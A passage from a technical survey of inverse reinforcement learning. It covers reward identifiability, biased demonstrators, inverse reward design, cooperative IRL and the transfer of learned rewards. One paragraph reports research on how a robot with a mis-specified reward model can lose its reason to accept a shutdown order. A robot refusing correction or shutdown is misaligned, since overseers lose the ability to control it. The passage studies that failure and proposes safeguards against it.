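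Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They do this by changing the person's choice probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. For example, if a driver once turned the wheel by 12.31 degrees, the constructed driver is unusually likely to choose 12.31 degrees but not 12.30. They think real people are unlikely to be like this.

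They then prove a positive result for people whose choices are "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person like it less. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence of the model

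where c measures how strongly the condition holds. A better human model therefore lowers the limit on how wrong the reward can be.

The limit can still be very loose. For a person whose discount factor is γ* when the model assumes γ, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula gives about 11. A model that gives the five actions equal probability has a divergence of at most log 5 ≈ 1.6, whatever the person does. So for this small bias, the formula allows the model to be much worse than blind guessing.

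Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. As either bias grew, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, whose location the method had to infer.

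Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to copy them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and mixed in the policy that copied the players. As they mixed in more of it, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

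This is good evidence for problems where the designer already knows the form of the reward and is missing only one number, but it is weaker evidence about people in general. The model in the human experiment improved by mixing in the policy that produced the data, so it was bound to approach the truth. Researchers who study real people don't have that policy. Skalse and Abate add that squared distance is a poor measure of error, because two tiny rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, and that they leave open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

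The kind of bias seems to matter more than the amount. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that irrational people are sometimes easier to learn from than rational ones, provided the robot knows how they are irrational. Treating everyone as Boltzmann-rational impaired the robot's learning much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

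### Learning the bias from data

If choosing the wrong bias is so harmful, perhaps a machine could learn the bias along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Because of the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version of their method also used the true rewards for some tasks. For another, they assumed that the person is close to optimal, so they began with a network that imitated an optimal planner.

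They tested the method on twelve simulated demonstrators in small mazes. Some were optimal, some put off unpleasant things or misjudged risks, and half also chose with Boltzmann noise. The table gives the percentage of the available reward that an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method correctly predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

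| Method | Average of 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 61.3 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 59.8 |
| Network, learns bias with some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 |
| Network, learns bias from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 63.6 |
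| Network, learns bias from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planner, fixed assumption | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 25.7 |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network is only an approximate planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, about ten points more than any of the networks. They conclude that the loss from approximation outweighs the gain from learning the bias. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. With the noisy Boltzmann demonstrator, the exact planner fell to 8.7%. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was well below that of the two successful learning methods.

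The last two rows also show that good predictions can reveal little about what a demonstrator wants. The network that learned from scratch predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves best, but its inferred rewards were the worst, and almost worthless. The exact planner's inferred rewards were nearly perfect, although it predicted only about a quarter of the moves, perhaps partly because several moves were often equally good.

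The same thing can happen with long-term plans. If a student revises for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth, a model that assumes she simply loves revising predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model that includes the exam but slightly misjudges how she plans could easily be less accurate.

### A written reward as evidence

Even a perfect account of what the demonstrator wants may not match what the designer wants. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn. For example, the customers whose driving trains a company's car may enjoy speeding, while the company wants the car to keep to the speed limit.

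Designers can also state their wishes directly by writing a reward function, but they often leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than the definition of it. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in those, so the robot should assume only that the reward leads to good behaviour in those situations.

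Let w be the weights of the true reward, and let φ̃ be the average feature totals that a robot collects in the training environment if it follows the written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w from the written reward. Suppose the designer, Alice, tests her robot on grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. The lava total in φ̃ is zero for every reward she could have written, so the weight on lava has no effect on the probability that she would write any particular one. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

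A robot that maximises expected return may cross the lava even if it is unsure what lava is worth. Suppose a detour is worth 8, and a short path is worth 10 plus the value of the one lava square it crosses. If the robot thinks the lava could be worth anything from −20 to +20, with an average of zero, the short path has the higher expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. In that case the short path is worth −10, so the robot takes the detour.

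In the experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simple version the robot could recognise lava. In the harder version it saw only 50 numbers for each square and had no sensor built to detect lava. A robot that used inverse reward design drove into the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The advantage was clearest when Alice fitted her reward directly to the raw numbers. When she first trained a classifier to label each square, every method did worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

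The main objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise themselves, is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would drive around a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention. In the kitchen, if the designer had tested only routes A and B, the robot would avoid the harmless route C as well as route D. But it would at least represent its uncertainty about C and D, and the researchers suggest it could use this to decide what to ask the designer. They also acknowledge that the method assumes the designer's errors are simple and random. A designer with a systematic blind spot creates the same difficulty as a demonstrator with an unknown bias.

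### A demonstrator who teaches

In ordinary IRL, the expert does the task as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows a robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the heat for too long. The robot also shouldn't adopt the person's reward as its own, because then it would try to get coffee for itself.

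"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two players, a human who knows the reward parameter θ and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the human's reward. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the game's rules include neither teaching nor learning.

One example shows why expert behaviour isn't always the best demonstration. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips.

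| The human makes | The robot infers and makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips, as an expert working alone would | A preference for paperclips: 90 paperclips | 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84 |
| 1 of each | Near-indifference: 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

The human gives up 0.04 now and gains 3.2 later by making one of each. This works even if the robot uses ordinary IRL, which treats the human as an expert. Designers should therefore expect users who know a robot is learning from them to depart from expert behaviour. In a cooking task described in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes waits, even though waiting achieves nothing in itself, because picking up an ingredient could mislead the robot about the recipe.

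*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a robot learns less than it could when it uses plain IRL to interpret such a person. Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely, and the human takes an action that is the single best one for the first goal but tied with one other action for the second. Even if the human never makes mistakes, the robot can only become two-thirds sure of the first goal. If the action is the single best one for both goals, the robot learns nothing about which goal the human has. A human who wants to be understood can choose an action that distinguishes the goals, but the robot benefits fully only if it expects this kind of teaching.

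Cooperative IRL needs strong assumptions of its own. The human and the robot must interpret signals in the same way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real systems would have to handle coordination failures. The human must also know θ, and it's hard to assume that Bob does. The robot still needs a model of how people act on what they want, so the impossibility result still applies.

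If that model is wrong, the robot may also stop accepting correction. In principle, a robot that is unsure of the human's reward has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that its plan is bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases where a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes this reason. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on something easier to check than the whole model of human wants, such as one small verified module.

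Assistance games have also been hard to scale. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used about ten possible rewards or fewer, whereas its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. What people want also changes. The algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allow for this, but only if the sequence of changes is fixed before the game begins. The paper proves that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn.

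### What imitation inherits

The impossibility result doesn't apply to imitation, because copying an expert's behaviour doesn't require separating what the expert wants from how the expert chooses. But a learner that imitates an expert copies the expert's mistakes as well as their skill.

The policy that Hong and colleagues trained on their ten Lunar Lander players, for example, tended to crash short of the pad, as the players did. An IRL method that assumed skilled play might infer that the pad was wherever the players came down. Only a method that modelled how people misjudge gravity could infer where they were trying to go and then fly there. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer learning a reward to imitation when the machine has to outperform people, and that is when identifying the mistakes in people's behaviour matters most.

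An imitator can remove some mistakes without inferring what the expert wants. If it always takes the expert's most common action in each state, it drops occasional slips but keeps any mistake the expert makes most of the time. A robot that learned to do Bob's shopping this way would not buy the wrong brand of milk, but it would still buy the cigarettes.

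## Which parts of a reward can behaviour determine?

Even if we knew exactly how an expert turns wants into choices, and could watch the expert for as long as we liked, part of the reward would still be unknown.

The reward of zero everywhere, for instance, still fits any optimal expert. The feasible reward set contains all the rewards that explain the behaviour. For an optimal expert with occupancy measure d_E, a reward r belongs to the set if

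Σ d_E r ≥ Σ d_π r for every policy π

This set is large. If it contains two rewards, it also contains their sum and any positive multiple of either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) excludes the zero reward by requiring a reward's scores to be non-negative and add up to one. But a reward that gives every state-action pair the same score still meets both requirements.

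### Why mistakes are informative

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. If the kitchen expert always takes route A, we learn that no route is better, but the others could be worse by any amount. The noisily optimal expert of maximum-entropy IRL takes every action sometimes and worse actions less often, so the frequencies show how much worse each action is. The zero reward also no longer fits the demonstrations, since an expert with that reward would choose completely at random.

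Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what cannot be determined about the reward even with unlimited data from each kind of expert. They allowed the reward to depend on the next state, and assumed that when several actions are tied for best, an optimal expert uses all of them.

| Expert | What we observe | What stays unknown |
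|---|---|---|
| Noisy | The policy in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible next states |
| Noisy | Unlimited recordings | The same, plus the reward for any step that nobody can reach |
| Optimal | The policy in every state | Also how much worse the rejected actions are |
| Optimal | Unlimited recordings | Also almost everything about states the expert never visits |

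In the last row, the only limit on the rewards in unvisited states is that a detour into them can't have been worth making.

### The identification theorem

For a noisy expert and a reward r(s, a), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give the exact result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Kang traces it back to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. The theorem starts from the formula behind AIRL, now with random outcomes and a noise level λ, which is the weight on the entropy bonus:

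λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Here V is again the expert's expected return, including the bonus, and E is the average over possible next states. Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Unlimited data determine π and the transition probabilities, but not V. The theorem is that any function v can replace V. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, under which a noisy expert behaves exactly as observed. The rewards from two different choices differ only by potential shaping.

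To see why any v works, take the reward that v produces, and let g be the difference between its real value function and v, divided by λ. The equations for the noisy expert then reduce to

exp g(s) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ E[g(s′)])

The right-hand side is an average that can't be less than exp(γ g_min), so in the state where g is smallest, g_min ≥ γ g_min. Because γ is below 1, g_min can't be negative. The same argument shows that the largest value of g can't be positive, so g is zero everywhere and v is the value function.

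The expert's policy leaves one unknown in the reward for each state. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers, but the policy provides only 400 independent ones because the probabilities in each state add up to one, which leaves 100 undetermined. The expert's choices depend on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what it leads to, so they don't reveal how much comes from each. For example, we can't tell whether someone walks to the fridge because they want milk or because they enjoy walking.

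Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to tasks with a time limit and to continuous states and actions. In their version, behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and changes on state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero. They also prove that all noisy experts in the same environment miss the same pairs, whatever their rewards. These pairs therefore depend on the environment and the starting point, and with finitely many states and actions, they are only the pairs that no expert could reach.

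This holds for unlimited data, and a finite sample tells us much less about the reward. Suppose route C is worth 5 less than route A to the kitchen expert, and route D, where the vase breaks, is worth 15 less. With a noise level of 1, the expert takes C about once in 200 trips and D about once in 4.4 million. After four trips, we would probably have seen neither. After a few thousand, we could estimate C's score but would have little more than an upper limit on D's.

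Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. However, their measure scales each error by how much it would change the expert's behaviour in that environment. An error about route D would change the expert's behaviour almost not at all, so it can stay large while the measured error becomes small.

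### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues call the remaining ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. For example, a noisy expert's behaviour provides enough information to find the best policy in the expert's own environment, because shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

Recordings of an optimal expert are also enough for this purpose if the learner starts where the expert started and finds the best policy, but learners often stop before finding it. If the expert always takes route A, some feasible rewards rank D above C, and these could push a learner that never fully settles on A towards the vase.

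The ambiguity can do serious harm in a new environment, even with a noisy expert. Suppose a driver turns into a street that is clear half the time and jammed half the time, and does not care which. A reward of +100 for a clear street and −100 for a jammed one averages zero, so it fits the driver's behaviour. If new traffic lights make the street clear 60% of the time, the average becomes +20, and replacing 100 with another number could make it any value. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour can assign any average score. A reward r(s, a) that ignores the next state avoids this problem, but not the problem of shaping.

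Transport researchers care about this because they want to predict how people will respond to changes. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces current traffic may not credibly predict the effects of a new toll or a road closure.

Asking people to compare behaviours can reveal more about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that, in theory, unlimited noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step. A person can compare a single step with doing nothing, which isolates that step's reward from everything that follows. But the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, because the method infers the size of each reward from how often people contradict themselves.

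### The same wants in two environments

Another remedy is to watch the expert in a different environment. At the junction from earlier, going right earns 1 and going left earns nothing. Suppose we watch the expert there before and after someone swaps the destinations L and R. The table shows how often the expert would go right under four rewards, with a noise level of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

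| Reward | Goes right before the swap | Goes right after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for going right (the true reward) | 73% | 73% |
| 1.11 for being at R | 73% | 27% |
| 9 for going left, 1 for going right, −10 at L | 73% | Almost never |
| 5 for going left, 6 for going right | 73% | 73% |

All four rewards fit the demonstrations from before the swap, but the second and third do not fit those from after it. The new demonstrations therefore show that the expert cares about the move and not the place.

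The demonstrations don't rule out the fourth reward, and it can cause problems in a different building. If the robot later works where the left door is locked, going left leaves it at the junction. It then earns 5 every time it pushes the door, which is worth 50 in total if it pushes forever. Going right ends the task for only 6, so the robot keeps pushing. Watching the expert in that building would rule this reward out, because someone who earned 5 for each push would hardly ever leave.

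Cao and colleagues give a condition under which two environments are enough. Let w be a function on states in the first environment, with discount factor γ, and let w̃ be a function on states in the second, with discount factor γ̃. The pair of environments is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

holds only when at least one of the two functions is constant. (E and Ẽ are averages under the two sets of transition probabilities.) Two noisy experts with the same reward then determine it up to an added constant.

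Each side of the equation is a shaping term. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition by noting that identification fails if shaping in one environment can change the reward in the same way as shaping in the other. At the junction, adding 5 to both moves counts as shaping before and after the swap, because nothing leads back to the junction. The swap therefore doesn't meet the condition, even though it settles the question of left and right.

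Two environments are often enough in principle. With 20 states and 5 actions, the condition consists of 100 equations in 40 unknowns, so non-constant solutions are unlikely if the actions have varied effects. We can also watch different people in each environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the result for two experts who share a reward. If no single reward explains both sets of behaviour, we learn that one of our assumptions is wrong, which we couldn't learn from one environment.

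But the two environments must differ enough. Cao and colleagues point out that if the equations nearly have another solution, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. With one step left, the expert's choices depend only on the immediate rewards and a known final reward, so they show how the immediate rewards compare. Earlier choices then show how the states compare. Cao and colleagues prove that these comparisons can determine the reward up to a constant. In a world without randomness, they do so if the expert can wait at the starting state and has time to reach any other state with at least one step to spare. The method only works if the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches.

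### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments they come from. A robotics lab can easily change an object's friction or weight, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues study a learner that has a fixed list of environments and chooses where the expert will demonstrate next. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily optimal with a known noise level. They measure success by the largest loss in the expert's true return when an agent trains on the learned reward in any environment on the list.

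The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the environments in turn. It knows too little about the reward to judge which ones are informative.
2. In the active phase, it uses its current estimate to predict how sensitive the expert's behaviour in each environment would be to changes in the reward. It chooses the environment that adds most to what it already knows, then updates the estimate.

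The sensitivity of the expert's behaviour to changes in the reward is a useful guide because it is zero for exactly the changes that demonstrations in a given environment cannot reveal, such as shaping. A demonstration is very informative if the expert's behaviour in that environment depends strongly on a part of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the worst-case loss shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The bound depends on how many independent parts of the reward the list of environments can reveal. The number of environments in the list affects the bound only through the length of the warm-up. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that no environment in the list reveals. Only a better list can reduce this term, however many demonstrations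 are added.

They tested this on random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and they then tried the results on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst-case loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In the first column, the listed environments differ from each other to a similar degree, while in the second, some are alike and others are very different.

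| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward, learned in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

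Most of the improvement in the first column comes from using several environments rather than one. Choosing them carefully matters more in the second column, where cycling through them in turn wastes demonstrations on environments that reveal the same parts of the reward. If all ten environments reveal the same parts, the choice makes no difference.

The bottom three rows fit poorly with the view that rewards transfer better than policies. Behavioural cloning lost less than IRL, even though it used the same policy everywhere and the IRL agent could retrain in each new environment. A reward learned from a single environment did worse than no reward. The environments were random, so a new one may have little in common with the old one, and the results could differ in more realistic tasks.

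In a second test, the list contained 100 small mazes, in which the expert moved towards goals of different values. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking turns reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares all have the same reward.

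The version that performed best lacks the guarantee. The proof requires the warm-up, but the right length for it can't be calculated because it depends on the unknown reward. Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up.

### Demonstrators who fall short

All these results need experts whose noise follows a known formula. Kim and colleagues replace the formula with a limit. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a tolerance ε_k, which is the most return that the demonstrator could be losing compared with the best policy. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their tolerance under it:

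(best possible return under r) − Σ d_k r ≤ ε_k for every k

Here d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to one. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same.

Suppose three people carry cups across the kitchen without breaking the vase, one always by route A, one by B and one by C. If all three tolerances are zero, A, B and C must share the highest score. The feasible rewards include ⅓ for each of these routes and 0 for the fourth route, D, which is what the designer wants. They also include ¼ for all four routes, because nobody has shown that D is worse.

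Suppose the third person takes route D, and breaks the vase, on one trip in ten. This loses 1/30 under the designer's reward, so the tolerance must be at least that large. The set then also contains the scores 0.26, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.25, which put D above C, so even with this small allowance for mistakes, the demonstrations no longer establish that C is better than D.

Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator always shrinks the set if

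ε < α / N

where α is the share of the demonstrator's time spent on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before, and N is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators had visited. The reason is that one feasible reward scores all the visited pairs equally and everything else at zero. Under that reward the newcomer loses α/N, so a smaller tolerance rules it out.

The set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations can come close to the one we would get from an optimal expert in two ways. One is for some mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost optimally, with small tolerances. The other is for every seriously wrong reward to give some demonstrator a loss above their tolerance, which can happen even if no demonstrator is good. This second way requires tolerances close to the demonstrators' real losses, because a tolerance that is too generous excludes few rewards and one that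 is too strict can exclude the true reward. Someone therefore has to know roughly how much each demonstrator is losing before knowing the reward that defines the loss. Even then, the result is a set of rewards, and using it to choose a policy is a separate problem.

### What the guarantees take for granted

The multi-environment results compare behaviour across settings, so they hold only if the expert is equally noisy in each one. Suppose the expert at the junction takes more care after the swap, because the layout is new, and goes right 88% of the time instead of 73%. If we assume that the noise level stayed at 1, the data fit a reward of 1.5 for going right and a penalty of about 0.56 for being at R. That penalty comes from the expert's extra care, not from any dislike of R.

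The data would be exactly the same if the noise stayed constant but the expert had come to value going right twice as much. Every method in this section that combines environments assumes that the expert's values don't change between them. But people do want different things in different settings; a driver, for example, may care more about braking gently when there is a child in the car. Villin and colleagues allow for some error in the noise level, but this adds a loss proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

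The learner also needs the right features. If the features of a kitchen leave out the vase, the learner cannot give it a weight, even after demonstrations in a hundred differently arranged kitchens. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues gave the learner a complete list of states and actions, and their simulated experts followed the assumed noise model exactly. They leave larger environments and learned features to future work.

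There is still little evidence from real behaviour. Tran and colleagues reviewed research on how people choose routes and plan their days, and found only limited evidence that models learned on one transport network work on another.

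## How far does a learned reward hold away from the demonstrations?

An optimal expert's behaviour gives almost no information about states the expert never visits, so the scores a learned reward gives those states come mostly from the learning algorithm. In a simple enough task, we can see these scores by plotting the reward.

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *BC-IRL* with a point that moves around a plane and has to finish at the centre. The demonstrations were four paths of five steps each, one from each corner. Ideally, the reward would rise steadily towards the centre from every direction. Maximum-entropy methods instead learned an X-shaped reward, with high scores along the demonstrated paths and low scores everywhere else. Their own method, BC-IRL, learned a reward that varied smoothly with distance to the goal across the whole plane.

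They then froze each reward and trained new policies on it from scratch, first with the old starting points and then with new ones. The table shows the squared distance from the goal at the end of a trip, over three training runs. Guided cost learning and f-IRL are two other maximum-entropy methods. The exact version calculates the sum over all paths directly instead of estimating it from samples.

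| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Exact maximum entropy | None | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

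f-IRL's reward is the clearest case of one local to the demonstrated states, because it worked from the old starting states and failed from the new ones. Guided cost learning's reward was local to the policy trained alongside it. That policy reached the goal, but a new policy trained on the same reward ended far from the goal, even when it began from the old starting states.

The results for AIRL and exact maximum entropy are less clear because their errors are so large. Szot and colleagues call these standard errors, but three non-negative distances that average 0.53 can't have a standard error of 0.78. If the figures are standard deviations between runs, then one AIRL run ended about 1.4 from the goal and the other two less than 0.2 from it. One run of exact maximum entropy ended about 1.1 away and the other two almost at the goal. Most of BC-IRL's advantage over these two methods would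 then come from one failed run of each.

### How BC-IRL learns the bowl

BC-IRL judges a reward by what a learner does after training on it. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy, score the states it visits with the current reward, and improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning.
2. Compare the improved policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. The loss is the average squared difference.
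3. Calculate how each reward parameter affected the improved policy, and change the reward in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

The third step uses the chain rule. If ψ stands for the reward's parameters, θ′ for the improved policy's parameters and L for the loss, then

∂L/∂ψ = ∂L/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂ψ

The last factor depends on the scores of all the states the learner passed through, including those far from any demonstration. Each of these scores goes up if a higher score would have made the learner act more like the expert. Under maximum entropy, by contrast, the score of a state that the expert never visits goes down whenever the learner goes there, even if the state is right next to the goal.

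The demonstrations fit the bowl and the X equally well, so they don't prove that the bowl is correct. If the floor were wet everywhere except along the four paths, the X would be the better reward, and a robot trained on the bowl would walk straight across the wet floor.

### Uninformative rewards and wrong rewards

A policy trained on AIRL's reward did reach the goal from the new starts when given three times as much training, finishing at 0.08. All four demonstrations end at the centre, so the X peaks in roughly the right place. Away from the arms it is nearly flat, and a new learner has to find the peak by trial and error.

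The reward was therefore uninformative in these states, but not wrong. A wrong reward would be higher somewhere other than at the goal, and more training would only make the learner better at reaching that place.

Even a correct reward can be uninformative. In a second version of the task, an obstacle blocked the way to the centre. Szot and colleagues handwrote one reward function that rewarded only reaching the goal, and policies trained on it failed to get any closer. Another handwritten function rewarded every reduction in distance, and it worked better than the one BC-IRL had learned. BC-IRL's reward didn't transfer well. The policy trained alongside it finished at a distance of 0.08 from the goal, but new policies finished at 0.62 when they began at the old starting points and 0.79 when they began at new ones. Exact maximum entropy did about as well from the new starting points, at 0.83.

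Some of the flatness may be intentional. Szot and colleagues followed the usual practice of discarding AIRL's shaping term, but a learner far from the demonstrations needs the long-run values that this term is meant to contain. BC-IRL tends the other way because it evaluates a reward after a single step of policy improvement, which favours rewards that are quick to learn from.

A flat region is fairly harmless if the learner only has to cross it, but much worse if the states inside it differ in ways that matter to the designer. In the kitchen, a reward that gives routes C and D the same low score contains no information about the vase, and extra training can't supply it.

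### A robot arm with new goals

Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides. The tests used larger cubes, up to about 21 times the volume. The table shows how often the arm succeeded.

| What the researchers moved to the new setting | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
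|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL's reward, with a new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL's reward, with a new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's policy, unchanged | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL's policy, unchanged | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning's policy, unchanged | 86% | 56% | 35% |

BC-IRL's 76% has an error of 16 points, and another table in the same paper lists AIRL's result as 38% instead of 34%, but the gap between the two methods is large either way. In the 40 cm cube, both learned rewards did much better than any copied policy, which supports the view that rewards transfer better than policies. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward no longer had this advantage.

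More demonstrations from the same small cube didn't help AIRL. In the largest cube, the reward it learned from five demonstrations led to 42% success, and the reward it learned from 100 led to 38%.

When the tests left out the original region, AIRL's policy succeeded 74% of the time in the smallest cube without further training, but only 5% of the time after further training on AIRL's own reward. A new policy trained from scratch on that reward succeeded almost every time, so the problem may lie in how the old policy and the reward interact during training rather than in the reward alone. Szot and colleagues don't explain the drop.

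### Guiding a lost learner back

If a reward is only uninformative, one remedy is to add guidance. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, combine a discriminator with a function p(s) that estimates how many steps a learner in state s needs to get back to a state from the demonstrations. Training holds p at zero in the expert's states and pushes it up in the learner's, subject to the limit

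p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ

whenever the learner has moved from s to s′, where ζ is the cost of one step. The estimate can then rise only as far as the shortest known way back allows. If d(s, a) is the discriminator's score and λ is a weight, the full reward is

d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

Apart from the discount factor, the second term is potential shaping with Φ = −p, so it should guide the learner without much effect on which policy is best.

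Because there are only a few demonstrations of the target task, the discriminator also learns from demonstrations of related tasks. In maze, block-stacking and robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competing method on each task.

A robot can't always get back to the expert's states, though. Once it has broken the vase, it can never return to a state in which the vase is whole. The estimate p then rises to its maximum in every state the robot can still reach, so the guidance disappears.

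Shaping also can't repair a reward that doesn't support the right behaviour. According to *EvIL* (2024), rewards from modern deep IRL algorithms "do not admit effective retraining". Its method first changes how the reward is learned, so that a new policy can match the expert, and then learns a separate shaping term to speed up retraining.

### Adding up the discriminators

A discriminator contains very little information by the end of a successful run. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, keep the earlier discriminators and add them together. If p(x) is the expert's probability of taking path x, and q₀(x) is the probability under the starting policy, the reward is

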